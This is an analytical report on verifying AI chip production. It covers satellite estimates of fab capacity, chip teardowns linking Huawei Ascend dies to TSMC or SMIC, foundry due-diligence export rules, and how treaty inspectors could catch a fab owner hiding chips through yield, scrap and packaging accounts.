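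The first row uses TSMC's plan for just over a million wafers a year. In the second row, the cleanroom area of 58,000 m² per phase comes from TSMC (2022), and the wafer count is Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC's entire 5 nm and 3 nm output. Fab 18's output must be somewhat lower, because TSMC's Arizona site also makes 5 nm-class wafers. The Kumamoto capacity is a TrendForce forecast, reported in I-Connect007's *TSMC’s Kumamoto Plant (JASM) Grand Opening Poised to Shape Japan’s Semiconductor Landscape*.

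A reasonable rule is half a wafer a month per square metre for leading-edge processes and one wafer for 28 nm-class processes, which have fewer steps. Based on this small sample, a leading-edge fab's capacity could be up to 40% higher than this estimate. An analyst who doesn't know which process a fab uses could be wrong by a factor of two.

Reporters already make this kind of estimate. TSMC said only that its third Arizona fab would have about twice the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab, and AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* inferred around 25,000 wafer starts a month from that. TSMC describes the phases of Fab 18 in the same way, so the rule gives 29,000 wafer starts a month, or 41,000 at the highest density in the table.

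Satellite images show a fab's roof but not how much cleanroom is under it. Micron expects each of its planned fabs in Clay, New York, to occupy about 111,000 m² of land and contain half that much cleanroom, 56,000 m². A building with two cleanroom levels could have twice as much cleanroom under the same roof. Total floor area is a poor substitute for cleanroom area, because the cleanroom makes up only 17% of the floor area in TSMC's 2018 plan for Fab 18.

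If cleanroom takes up half the area under a 100,000 m² roof, the building would have enough for 25,000 leading-edge wafers a month, or 50,000 at 28 nm. Nikkei puts China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity at 45,000. The difference is about the leading-edge capacity of one such building. Satellite images could easily show whether that building exists, but not which chips it makes.

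### Three plants in Shenzhen

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on three new plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. The newspaper compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *FT*. The images came from the satellite company Planet Labs, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Huawei reportedly ran one plant, which made 7 nm phone and AI chips, while the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure ran the other two.

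The satellite images showed when the plants were built and that they looked alike. The newspaper linked the plants to Huawei using people familiar with the matter and visits near the sites, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*.

*Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (Tsai and Li) disputes part of this account, reporting that the plant identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. It also cites satellite analysis by the South Korean outlet The Elec, which suggested that SwaySure ran three fabs. The plant could therefore make either AI processors or memory. This is a serious ambiguity for estimates of Huawei's output, because memory was scarcer than logic wafers in 2026. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were working together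 on a memory fab in Shenzhen, but this doesn't settle who ran the plant in the 2025 images.

Totals for Huawei's whole network are even less reliable. Tsai and Li relay a count of at least 11 fabs, but their article attributes five to SiEn, two each to PXW and Pensun, and three to SwaySure, which already makes 12. It also lists SwaySure among the firms with processes below 7 nm, which is hard to believe of a memory maker.

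SemiAnalysis combined images with ownership records in its 2024 study of the network. Patel and colleagues found that Pensun was building a fab next to SMIC, and Pengjin was building one across the street from PXW. In each pair, only one company was on the US Entity List. The images support the suspicion that the neighbours could share machines, but don't show any sharing.

The wafer bridge between two SMIC buildings is stronger evidence because its purpose is to move wafers, but ordinary fabs have similar links. *A strong signal for the future*, from the German chipmaker Infineon, describes an automatic system that carries wafers from the company's existing production rooms to its new cleanroom. To show that SMIC was evading controls, an investigator would need records of which wafers crossed the bridge and which machines processed them.

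### CXMT's site in Hefei

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues published an image of CXMT's memory complex in Hefei, which they called one of the largest in the world. They put the company's capacity at slightly over 250,000 wafers a month and expected it to reach 300,000 by the end of the year. The image covers only part of that capacity, because CXMT's three fabs are split between Hefei and Beijing, according to MERICS, a German China research institute. CXMT was also planning larger plants in Shanghai.

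More satellite images of CXMT's complex in Hefei would do little to improve estimates of AI chip supply. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory, the memory Huawei most needs, to rise sixfold during 2026, from less than 2% of the company's wafers. CXMT could make most of that change by converting lines inside existing buildings, so it might not be visible from above. A 2026 map image of the complex in *China’s Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) has the same limitation.

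### What public records add

Permits and subsidy decisions often contain details that satellite images lack. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024) gives the address of TSMC's Arizona site and describes plans to install machines in up to three fabs. NIST, the US agency that handled the subsidy, lists the processes for each fab: 4 nm and 5 nm in the first, 3 nm in the second, and 2 nm and A16 in the third. For a TSMC-led fab in Dresden, the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure* gives the processes (28/22 nm and 16/12 nm) and the planned output of 480,000 wafers a year.

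These plans go out of date. NIST's page lists 2028 as the start of production at the second Arizona fab, but TSMC now expects the third quarter of 2027. Micron's final environmental statement, released on 7 November 2025, disclosed that the first two fabs in Clay would open two to three years late, as ConstructConnect and Cleanroom Technology's *Construction delayed for $100bn semiconductor fabrication plant in New York* reported. A satellite image taken that month could have shown how little Micron had built, but not the new schedule.

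Images can then show whether a company is keeping to its revised plan. CFi.CN's *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026) describes a brokerage report that used images from China's Jilin-1 satellites to check Micron's and TSMC's building sites in August 2026. Micron had poured the first concrete in New York, and its sites elsewhere broadly matched its public statements. The report is good evidence that satellites can track construction, but both companies publish their progress. The brokerage was also recommending shares in cleanroom builders, so it had an interest in finding construction on schedule.

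Chinese records are less helpful for identifying who controls a fab. Stokols found that the corporate registry lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen, but the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as an alias of SiCarrier. Tsai and Li report that the same city investor owns PXW, Pensun, SwaySure and Pengjin. A registry search can therefore connect these companies to one another and to the city, but not to Huawei.

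Tenders and job advertisements can fill some of the gaps. A tender for cleanroom equipment or specialty gases helps show when a fab is being fitted out, and an advertisement for engineers who can stack memory dies suggests what the fab will make. But both show what a company plans rather than what it produces, and the company name on them may be misleading. For example, Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier raised money for fabs that Huawei employees would staff.

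### Whether a fab is running

Heat is the most obvious sign that a fab is operating, since almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Wasil and colleagues include chip plants among the sites that thermal imaging could detect, but their detailed argument is about data centres. They warn that an owner could hide a data centre's heat by pumping it into a large body of water, and a fab's owner could do the same.

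*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026), estimates that four Huawei data centre buildings in Inner Mongolia could support 286 MW of computing equipment, based on the number and size of their cooling units. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves between a satellite's recordings of different colours. Cottier and Bye conclude that three buildings were running and that the fourth was finished but not running.

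Thermal images could show that a fab is cooling something, but not how many wafers it is making. A fab has to filter its cleanroom air and hold it at a steady temperature even when orders are low, and many of its machines stay switched on. TSMC's 5 nm lines ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2023, and thermal images might have looked much the same if the lines had been full. Analysts usually get utilisation figures from the companies. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), for example, gives Hua Hong's own figure of 102.8% across all its fabs.

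Electricity readings would be more precise, but outsiders would need to get them from the power company or by spying. Koopmanschap and Barten note that data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories with continuous processes all draw steady power day and night. A fab also runs around the clock, so its load could look like any of these. A sudden rise from almost nothing would still be good evidence that a new fab had begun installing or testing machines.

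Water use may follow production more closely, because fabs rinse wafers after many steps, but changes in recycling can obscure the trend. TSMC aims to get 60% of the water at its Tainan site from reclaimed sources by 2030. Someone who saw only the site's fresh water use could mistake the switch to reclaimed water for a fall in production.

### Why a fab is easier to find than to interpret

The cleanroom in one phase of Fab 18 has 29 times the floor area of a 10 MW data centre, which is roughly the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably pick out. Offices, gas plants and water treatment make the site larger still. A leading-edge fab also takes years to build, so satellites can photograph it many times during construction.

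A data centre is easier to interpret than a fab, because its power capacity limits how many chips it can run. Even so, Cottier and Bye's estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for the three active buildings has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, and they had to infer from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. An analyst who starts from a fab's power or floor area has to estimate its wafer output, then the process, product and yield, none of which is visible from above.

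Cooling equipment can distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. At Horinger, another group of almost identical buildings had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged those buildings unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. In Chinese fabs, 7 nm and 28 nm lines are harder to tell apart because both use the same kind of DUV scanners and need similar cleanrooms.

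## Whether a teardown can prove which fab made a chip

A laboratory that cuts open a chip can usually tell which manufacturing process was used, and from that which company made it, because the spacing of transistors and wires differs between processes. Working out which of the company's fabs made the chip is much harder, and a single chip doesn't show how many others came from the same source.

### From package to process

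A full teardown destroys the chip. The usual steps are:

1. The laboratory notes the text on the package and X-rays it to see how many dies it holds and how large they are.
2. Technicians remove the lid, dissolve or grind away the packaging material, and read any markings on the dies.
3. They strip the wiring off one die layer by layer and photograph the circuit, which shows how the designer arranged processor cores, memory and other blocks.
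4. They cut very thin slices in two directions and image them with a transmission electron microscope, which can resolve details smaller than a nanometre.
5. They measure the spacing of transistors and wires in those images, and identify materials from the X-rays that the slice gives off under the electron beam.
6. They compare the results with chips whose maker they already know.

Ahmad and Wagner used this method on the Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. For comparison, they took apart a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. The table gives the spacings in nanometres. Most of the figures for N+2, SMIC's previous process, follow from the percentage changes they report.

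| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor gates | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Lowest wiring layer | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Second wiring layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Third wiring layer | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Fourth wiring layer | 44 | 44 | 40 |

A laboratory that measured only the gates and the third wiring layer couldn't tell SMIC's N+3 process from TSMC's N6. The second wiring layer clearly distinguishes them, because SMIC fits three wires into the width of two gates and TSMC fits only two. But TSMC has used the three-to-two ratio on some of its other processes, so an analyst needs to combine several measurements.

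The measurements also contain errors. On the N6 chip, the third wiring layer measured about 43 nm instead of the expected 40 nm. One slice through the Huawei chip looked like an unusual kind of logic until X-ray analysis showed that the cut had missed the graphics processor and gone through the memory beside it. Errors of a few nanometres could hide the difference in the fourth wiring layer, but not one as large as 38 nm versus 57 nm.

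For Huawei's AI chips of 2024 and 2025, the main candidates were SMIC's N+2 process and TSMC's older 7 nm process. The spacing in the second wiring layer should be about 42 nm on a die from SMIC and 57 nm on one from TSMC, whose N6 process largely kept the spacings of its 7 nm process. A competent laboratory is therefore unlikely to confuse a SMIC die with a TSMC one.

A new process is harder to attribute because nobody has a known sample of it. Analysts can instead look for features it shares with the same manufacturer's older processes. N+3 has the same spacing as N+2 in the fourth wiring layer and in the two thick layers at the top of the chip, and the same ratio of wires to gates. *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*, from TechInsights, a Canadian company that sells teardown reports, also places the chip on N+3. The agreement lends some support to the attribution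 because SemiAnalysis set up its laboratory to compete with TechInsights.

### What a maker could disguise

| Evidence | What it identifies | How someone could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the package | Brand, and often the packaging date | Print something else |
| Text on the die | Designer of a logic die, or maker of a memory die | Change it before making the masks |
| Layout of the circuit | The design | Redesign the chip |
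| Spacing, shapes and materials | The process | Develop a different process, which takes years |
| Code in the die's fuses | The wafer, if the foundry shares its records | Blow more fuses to corrupt the code |

Physical measurements can expose a false label. In one version of the Huawei phone, Ahmad and Wagner found memory with a CXMT part number and a packaging date in week 45 of 2025. They used X-ray images to estimate the size of the dies inside, and the resulting density matched what they knew of CXMT's process.

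An analyst can infer the company from the process only while one company runs that process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the foundry group Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Once Hua Hong makes chips with these processes, an N+3 die could come from either company. The two companies' dies might still differ in small details, but a laboratory would need known samples from both to identify them.

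Identifying the building is harder still, because TSMC makes 5 nm-class chips in both Tainan and Arizona and tries to make its fabs produce identical results. TSMC could probably identify the building by looking up the chip's fuse code in its production records, but an outsider would need access to those records.

### What the teardowns changed

SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips. SMIC had been making them since July 2021, before the US controls of October 2022, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020 and had been using Qualcomm processors without 5G in its best phones. In 2023, Huawei's Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on its N+2 process, showed that a Chinese fab could supply a flagship phone.

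After that it was natural to assume that SMIC also made Huawei's AI chips, and reports said it made the Ascend 910B. But in October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in a 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator. The result was so unexpected that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* still called it impossible for Huawei to sneak such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary.

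TechInsights had not published its findings when the news broke, so outsiders couldn't check the measurements. TSMC's reaction is better public evidence. Bicheno's *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (2024) reports that TechInsights alerted TSMC, which then informed the US authorities. Within days TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B, according to a Reuters report relayed in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). The teardown identified the design and the maker, but only TSMC's order records could connect them to a customer.

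TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that several samples contained TSMC dies and older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in 2024, and that TSMC had since halted production and sales.

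If TSMC is right, the 910C finding shows that Huawei was using up old stock, not that the leak continued. The teardown alone can't confirm this, because a die made in 2025 from the same design on the same process would look the same.

The 2026 teardown of the Kirin 9030 mainly showed how advanced a chip SMIC could make with DUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner warn against concluding from it that SMIC has overtaken Intel. The chip's lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, is finer than the 36 nm in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, but SMIC's N+3 process fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area than the densest version of Intel's process. The Ascend 950 reportedly uses N+3 too, but a teardown of a phone processor can't show who made the 950's dies.

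### How the dies reached Huawei

Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC supplied unpackaged dies, which Huawei's partners combined with memory, so TSMC did not see the finished product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry might not notice. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and even with the file it may struggle to judge how fast the chip will be. The bureau had told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's A100, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on an 826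 mm² die. At the same density, Huawei's 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion, so it would probably not have triggered this warning even with high-bandwidth memory attached.

The committee reports that TSMC has since cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. Notebookcheck wrote in October 2025 that the US had fined TSMC $1 billion, but ten months later the committee still described the penalty as a possibility. In January 2025 the bureau added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and issued the foundry due-diligence rule.

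### What foundries and packagers now have to report

Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip from a 16/14 nm process or below is a restricted AI chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes who can overcome the presumption by vouching for the chip:

- a designer that the bureau has approved, or an "authorized" one that meets its criteria
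- the foundry, if it packages the chip itself
- a packaging company that the bureau has approved

The transistor limit fell from 50 billion to between 30 and 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory. A foundry knows which process it used but often has to rely on the packager for the transistor count of the finished product. Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chip under this rule, because Chinese designers don't qualify. The Ascend die would probably also have been over the limit.

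Authorized designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a close US ally and can't have a Chinese parent company. They give information about themselves and their chips to the foundry, which passes it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) mentions quarterly reports from foundries and a vetting form for each authorized designer. This reporting covers designers that the bureau has not yet approved, so it would not give officials a full count of TSMC's AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant can remain authorized for only 180 days.

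For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule had legal force. Warren argued in July 2026 that it contained no licence requirement of its own and relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. If so, foundries could have sold AI chips to unvetted designers in third countries. Moolenaar's committee was also worried about this reading, although as far as it knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule.

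The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, kept the presumption but formally ended the worldwide licence requirement. It also left designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The location of a designer's parent company matters too, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The change targets Chinese companies that order through shell companies elsewhere, and Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers may lose some business as a result, as 이 reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026).

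CSIS expected the original rule to make Sophgo's method very difficult to repeat, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order chips for Huawei. The foundry's paperwork would then look correct, and a teardown could again be the first sign of a leak. Officials who spoke to CSIS estimated that TSMC had made more than two million dies before a teardown revealed the leak in Sophgo's case.

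### How many chips would measure the foreign share

One TSMC die in an Ascend proves that Huawei had a source of TSMC dies. The estimates of how many it had come from purchases and officials, not from teardowns. To measure the share of Huawei's chips with TSMC dies, investigators would need a random sample. For a result within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, the approximate size is:

chips = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.1²

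Here *p* is the true share. The required sample is largest, at 96 chips, when the share is one half. If three-quarters of the chips had TSMC dies, as in the earlier calculation for 2025, 72 would be enough. Investigators don't know the share beforehand, so they should plan for about 100. Huawei's total output hardly affects the sample size, but it does affect how many chips the margin of error represents. With a total of 805,000 chips, ten percentage points either way is about 80,000 chips.

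Smaller samples leave a lot of room for error even when every chip gives the same result. If five random chips all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have supplied up to 45% of the output. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 random chips, all with TSMC dies.

A hundred chips at about $20,000 each would cost about $2 million, which a government could easily afford. Not every chip would need the full procedure, because one measurement of the second wiring layer should distinguish TSMC's dies from SMIC's N+2 dies.

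The main difficulty is getting a random sample. Huawei sells most of its AI chips to companies in China, usually inside servers, and a foreign laboratory can only test the chips someone is willing to sell. Suppose half of all Ascends have TSMC dies, but those chips are twice as likely to reach a laboratory. About 67% of the sample would then have TSMC dies, and opening more chips would not correct the bias.

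Chips from the same server add little information if they come from the same batch. In that case, opening all eight chips in each of 12 servers would give about 12 independent results, not 96. The share of chips from each fab also changes as Huawei uses up its stock, so a sample from early 2025 could not represent the whole year.

Phones are easier to sample because anyone can buy them from many shops, but a single purchase can still mislead. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in some of the 16 GB Huawei phones they bought and CXMT memory in others. Someone who had opened only one phone could have concluded that Huawei got all its memory from one of those companies. For AI chips, a proper sample would require a list of every chip and the right to choose which ones to open, and no outside laboratory has either.

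## How many chips could be hidden from inspectors inside a fab

Inspectors working under an AI agreement could have a list of every chip and the right to choose which ones to examine, which an outside laboratory lacks. But the plant's owner would supply much of the data behind that list, and a dishonest owner could leave working chips off it, most easily by reporting them as faulty.

### What the inspectors would do

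The proposals describe fab inspections only briefly. Scher and Thiergart list human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that a fab stays below a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Combined with the nuclear methods that Baker adapts, these ideas suggest a routine like this:

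1. The owner declares the plant's layout, machines and stocks, and inspectors compare the declaration with the building.
2. Inspectors count the blank wafers that arrive, the wafers in process and the wafers that leave.
3. Cameras watch the places where wafers and dies are in storage, including the scrap room.
4. Inspectors record the identity of each working chip after its final test, and watch the destruction of the faulty ones.
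5. Inspectors interview staff and compare their accounts with the records.

Interviews would work best against schemes that need many accomplices. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that interviews are simple and have ample precedent, but that their effectiveness is unclear because some people lie well.

Inspectors would also have to decide where one plant ends and the next begins. SemiAnalysis treats two SMIC fabs linked by a wafer bridge as one. If inspectors counted wafers only at the doors of one of these fabs, they would miss any that crossed the bridge.

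### Material balance

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's accounts with a material balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses − closing stock

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely exactly zero, because measurements contain errors and some material sticks to equipment. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain. If a large plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, up to 80 kg could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so it uses cameras and seals as well as material accounting.

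Wafers are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate, numbered objects, but stopping the plant to count them is harder. According to an IAEA description cited by Baker, a full inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days and usually requires a shutdown. At $17,500 a wafer, losing two weeks of production would cost a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month about $240 million.

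Inspectors could open a random sample of wafer carriers instead. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, about 90,000 are in process at any time, in about 3,600 carriers that hold 25 each. Suppose the records listed 900 wafers that were no longer there, leaving 36 carriers empty. Opening about 230 carriers at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one empty carrier, according to the sampling formula given earlier.

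Yield makes chips harder to account for than nuclear material. A faulty die has the same size and weight as a working one, so inspectors could account for every die without knowing how many work. A fab's normal losses are also large and variable. Epoch AI puts typical die yield on advanced processes at 50–85%, and accidents cause further losses. Design & Reuse's *How the semiconductor industry is grappling with cybersecurity threats* (2025) warns that one interruption at a critical stage can damage thousands of wafers. An owner could blame such an accident for 900 missing wafers unless inspectors insisted on seeing the damaged ones.

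### What two points of yield could hide

A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each, makes 1.8 million dies a month. If two-thirds of the dies work, the fab has 1.2 million good dies and 600,000 faulty ones. An owner who understated the yield by two percentage points would hide 36,000 good dies a month, enough for 18,000 two-die chips, or 17,100 if 5% of packages fail.

A two-point drop would not prove cheating to inspectors, because 7 or 8% more defects would cause the same drop. The table ignores packaging losses and counts each two-die chip as 2.5 H100s, the figure used earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell.

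| Threshold | H100s | Two-die chips | Time needed at two points of yield | Understatement needed in a single month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of chips that MIRI's draft allows outside declared data centres | 16 | 7 | Under 20 minutes | 0.0008 points |
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days | 325 | 130 | 5 hours | 0.014 points |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably find | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1 week | 0.44 points |
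| Training run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days | 325,000 | 130,000 | 7 months | 14 points |

Baker's cost estimates assume that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. The fab in this example could hide 10,000 chips in 17 days and 100,000 in less than six months. If inspectors checked only the reported yield, they could not enforce any of the limits in the table except perhaps the last.

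### How further counts shrink the gap

After reporting good dies as faulty, the owner would still have to get them out of the fab and turn them into chips. Getting them out might be easy. At the standard wafer thickness of 0.775 mm, 36,000 dies the size of the H100's would weigh 53 kg and take up 23 litres, stacked without packing material.

Inspectors would do better to look at the scrap. Plants often test dies while they are still on the wafer, so faulty dies can travel to the packaging plant alongside the good ones. The packaging company UTAC (2021) describes customers sending wafers to its plant for probing, assembly and final testing. Inspectors at a packaging plant could require that every die on every wafer end up in a package, in storage or in supervised scrap.

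In the example, the owner would report 636,000 faulty dies a month. If the owner diverted the 36,000 that were actually good, the scrap would be almost 6% short. Inspectors who could count or weigh the scrap to within 0.1% would notice any shortage above about 640 dies, or 320 chips. This would cut the number of chips the owner could divert each month from 18,000 to about 320, and the inspectors wouldn't need to know the true yield.

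The owner could fill the gap with dummies, such as blank silicon or faulty dies from another product. But if 36,000 of the 636,000 were dummies, inspectors who examined about 40 at random would have a 90% chance of finding one. The same number of electrical tests would probably reveal good dies the owner had left in the scrap to collect later. To prevent a last-minute swap, the plant could declare its test results immediately and keep the scrap for a fixed period. Baker suggests a similar holding period for finished chips, based on an IAEA practice.

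Inspectors could also look for hidden chips by tracking memory. At eight stacks per chip, 18,000 hidden chips a month would need 144,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 3% of what the declared chips would use. If inspectors could match the memory makers' shipments to the stacks in packages to within 0.1%, the owner could divert enough stacks for at most 600 chips a month, even if the count of logic dies were completely false. The owner could get around this check with memory from a hidden stockpile, or by making chips that don't need high-bandwidth memory, as Huawei apparently did with the Ascend 950PR.

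The hidden dies would also need packaging. At about 13 chips per wafer, a secret line would have to process roughly 1,400 interposer wafers a month, or 2% of TSMC's estimated capacity for this kind of packaging at the end of 2025.

A cheat could avoid all these difficulties by hiding chips only after they were complete. The example fab makes enough good dies to attempt 600,000 packages a month, of which 30,000 would normally fail. Reporting a packaging yield of 93% instead of 95% would hide 12,000 finished chips, and the logic and memory accounts would both still balance. Inspectors therefore need to control failed packages especially tightly. MIRI's draft would count a broken chip as a working one until its certified destruction, and Scher and colleagues would also ban salvaging parts from broken chips without permission. If inspectors retested seven randomly chosen packages from the reported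 failures, they would have a 90% chance of finding a working one.

The owner could also cheat by processing wafers that never appear in the records. About 900 extra wafers a month would provide the same 36,000 good dies. The owner would have to buy the blank wafers secretly and find time on the machines, whose workload would rise by 3%. The instruments that Baker would fit to the machines could detect the extra processing. But inspectors would have to allow for the test wafers that every fab processes, which could help the owner hide the extra ones.

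Even very accurate counts could miss some diverted chips. A diversion of 320 chips a month adds up to about 9,600 H100-equivalents in a year, close to the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find. Random counting errors would partly cancel out over the year, making a steady theft easier to notice. But a consistent error, such as a scale that always read slightly high, would not cancel out, so the full amount could still go unnoticed. Baker points out that the errors allowed at each stage can add up to more than the agreement can tolerate, and the same applies to errors at several plants.

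A gap of that size would be acceptable for an agreement that banned only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, because hiding enough chips to complete one in 90 days would take more than 30 years. It would be far too large for MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. Enforcing that limit would require tracking every die from the wafer onwards. The codes that fabs burn into dies would help, but a faulty die's code may be unreadable, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers don't withstand a determined adversary.

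### Which checks reveal trade secrets

| Check | What a cheat would have to do | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in and out | Obtain unrecorded wafers or fake an accident | Total output |
| Results of wafer tests | Falsify them, and deceive or recruit the customer | Die yield |
| Scrap | Substitute dummies | Number of faulty dies |
| Memory and packaging materials | Find a secret source of both | Each customer's volumes |
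| Failed packages | Remove working chips before their destruction | Packaging yield |
| Chip designs | Disguise an AI chip as another product | The circuit itself |

Inspectors could count wafers, weigh sealed containers and film storage rooms without seeing the manufacturing process, but these checks would still reveal commercial secrets. Anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many chips came out can calculate the overall yield. To limit this, inspectors could use a sealed computer that takes in the counts and reports only whether they balance, but both sides would have to trust the computer.

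Checking designs is the most intrusive task, and a fab that also makes phone or network chips could hardly avoid it. Scher and Thiergart would give this work to a small group of experts from each country, under strict security. As a less intrusive first check, inspectors could photograph the dies from a distance that shows their outlines but not their circuits. The photographs would distinguish an 8 cm² AI die from a 1 cm² phone die, although a designer could split an AI chip into smaller dies.

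*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes the underlying problem as a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness a state needs to show compliance may make it less secure. Counting scrap seems to handle this tradeoff better than examining designs, because it greatly reduces the number of chips an owner can hide and reveals less about how to make them.

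### Missile plants and nuclear sites

Under arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union continuously monitored three missile assembly plants on each other's territory. According to Baker, 30 monitors were sent to live and work nearby. They watched the exits and perimeter with sensors or cameras and had an independent power supply. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed this monitoring for thirteen years.

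The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under that treaty, and the United States mostly confirmed Soviet and Russian compliance. After the plant inspections ended, Russia developed a new missile that broke the treaty, and the United States accused it of a violation about five years after development began. At a fab, monitors at the exits would have to search people and parcels for 53 kg of silicon a month.

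The IAEA's seals and cameras are more relevant to small objects. If a seal is intact, or a camera shows that nobody has touched a container, inspectors can rely on their previous count. Scher and colleagues quote the agency's figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. In a chip plant, this method would suit stored dies, scrap and finished chips, but not the production line, where machines constantly open the wafer carriers.

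The IAEA's safeguards may have deterred cheating at declared facilities, but we can't infer from its good record there how often they would catch a state that tried. Baker reports that Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert nuclear material but never carried out their plans, and that tiny amounts reportedly went missing in a few cases.

### What anyone has tried in chip plants

There appears to be no published trial of treaty inspections in a fab. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspections and continuous monitoring could be ready in less than a year, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates and assume strong political will. The US foundry rule that CSIS describes requires fabs and packaging companies to check their customers, but does not put inspectors in their plants.

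The closest working example is the security certification of plants that make chips for bank cards and similar products. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023) describes the rules at a packaging plant in Taiwan. The plant treats rejected dies as assets that need protection, stores and destroys them in a scrap room, and can deliver products in trucks with satellite tracking. It also plans for thieves looking for unregistered or defective chips. According to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, Germany's information security agency had given ten TSMC fabs this type of certification by February 2024.

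These plants already control scrap much as treaty inspectors would want, but the certification assumes that the owner is honest and that the danger comes from thieves, hackers and careless staff. Treaty inspectors would have to suspect the owner and would need their own cameras and sensors, which could be difficult to bring in. Manufacturing Dive quotes the head of a security company that works for TSMC as saying that the industry now strictly inspects devices entering its fabs. The owner might also tamper with the inspectors' equipment, a risk that nuclear inspectors address by sealing their cameras, authenticating the data and testing their instruments against known samples.

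A packaging plant that already controls its scrap would be a sensible place for a first trial. The trial could test how accurately inspectors count rejected dies and whether they notice when the owner secretly removes some.
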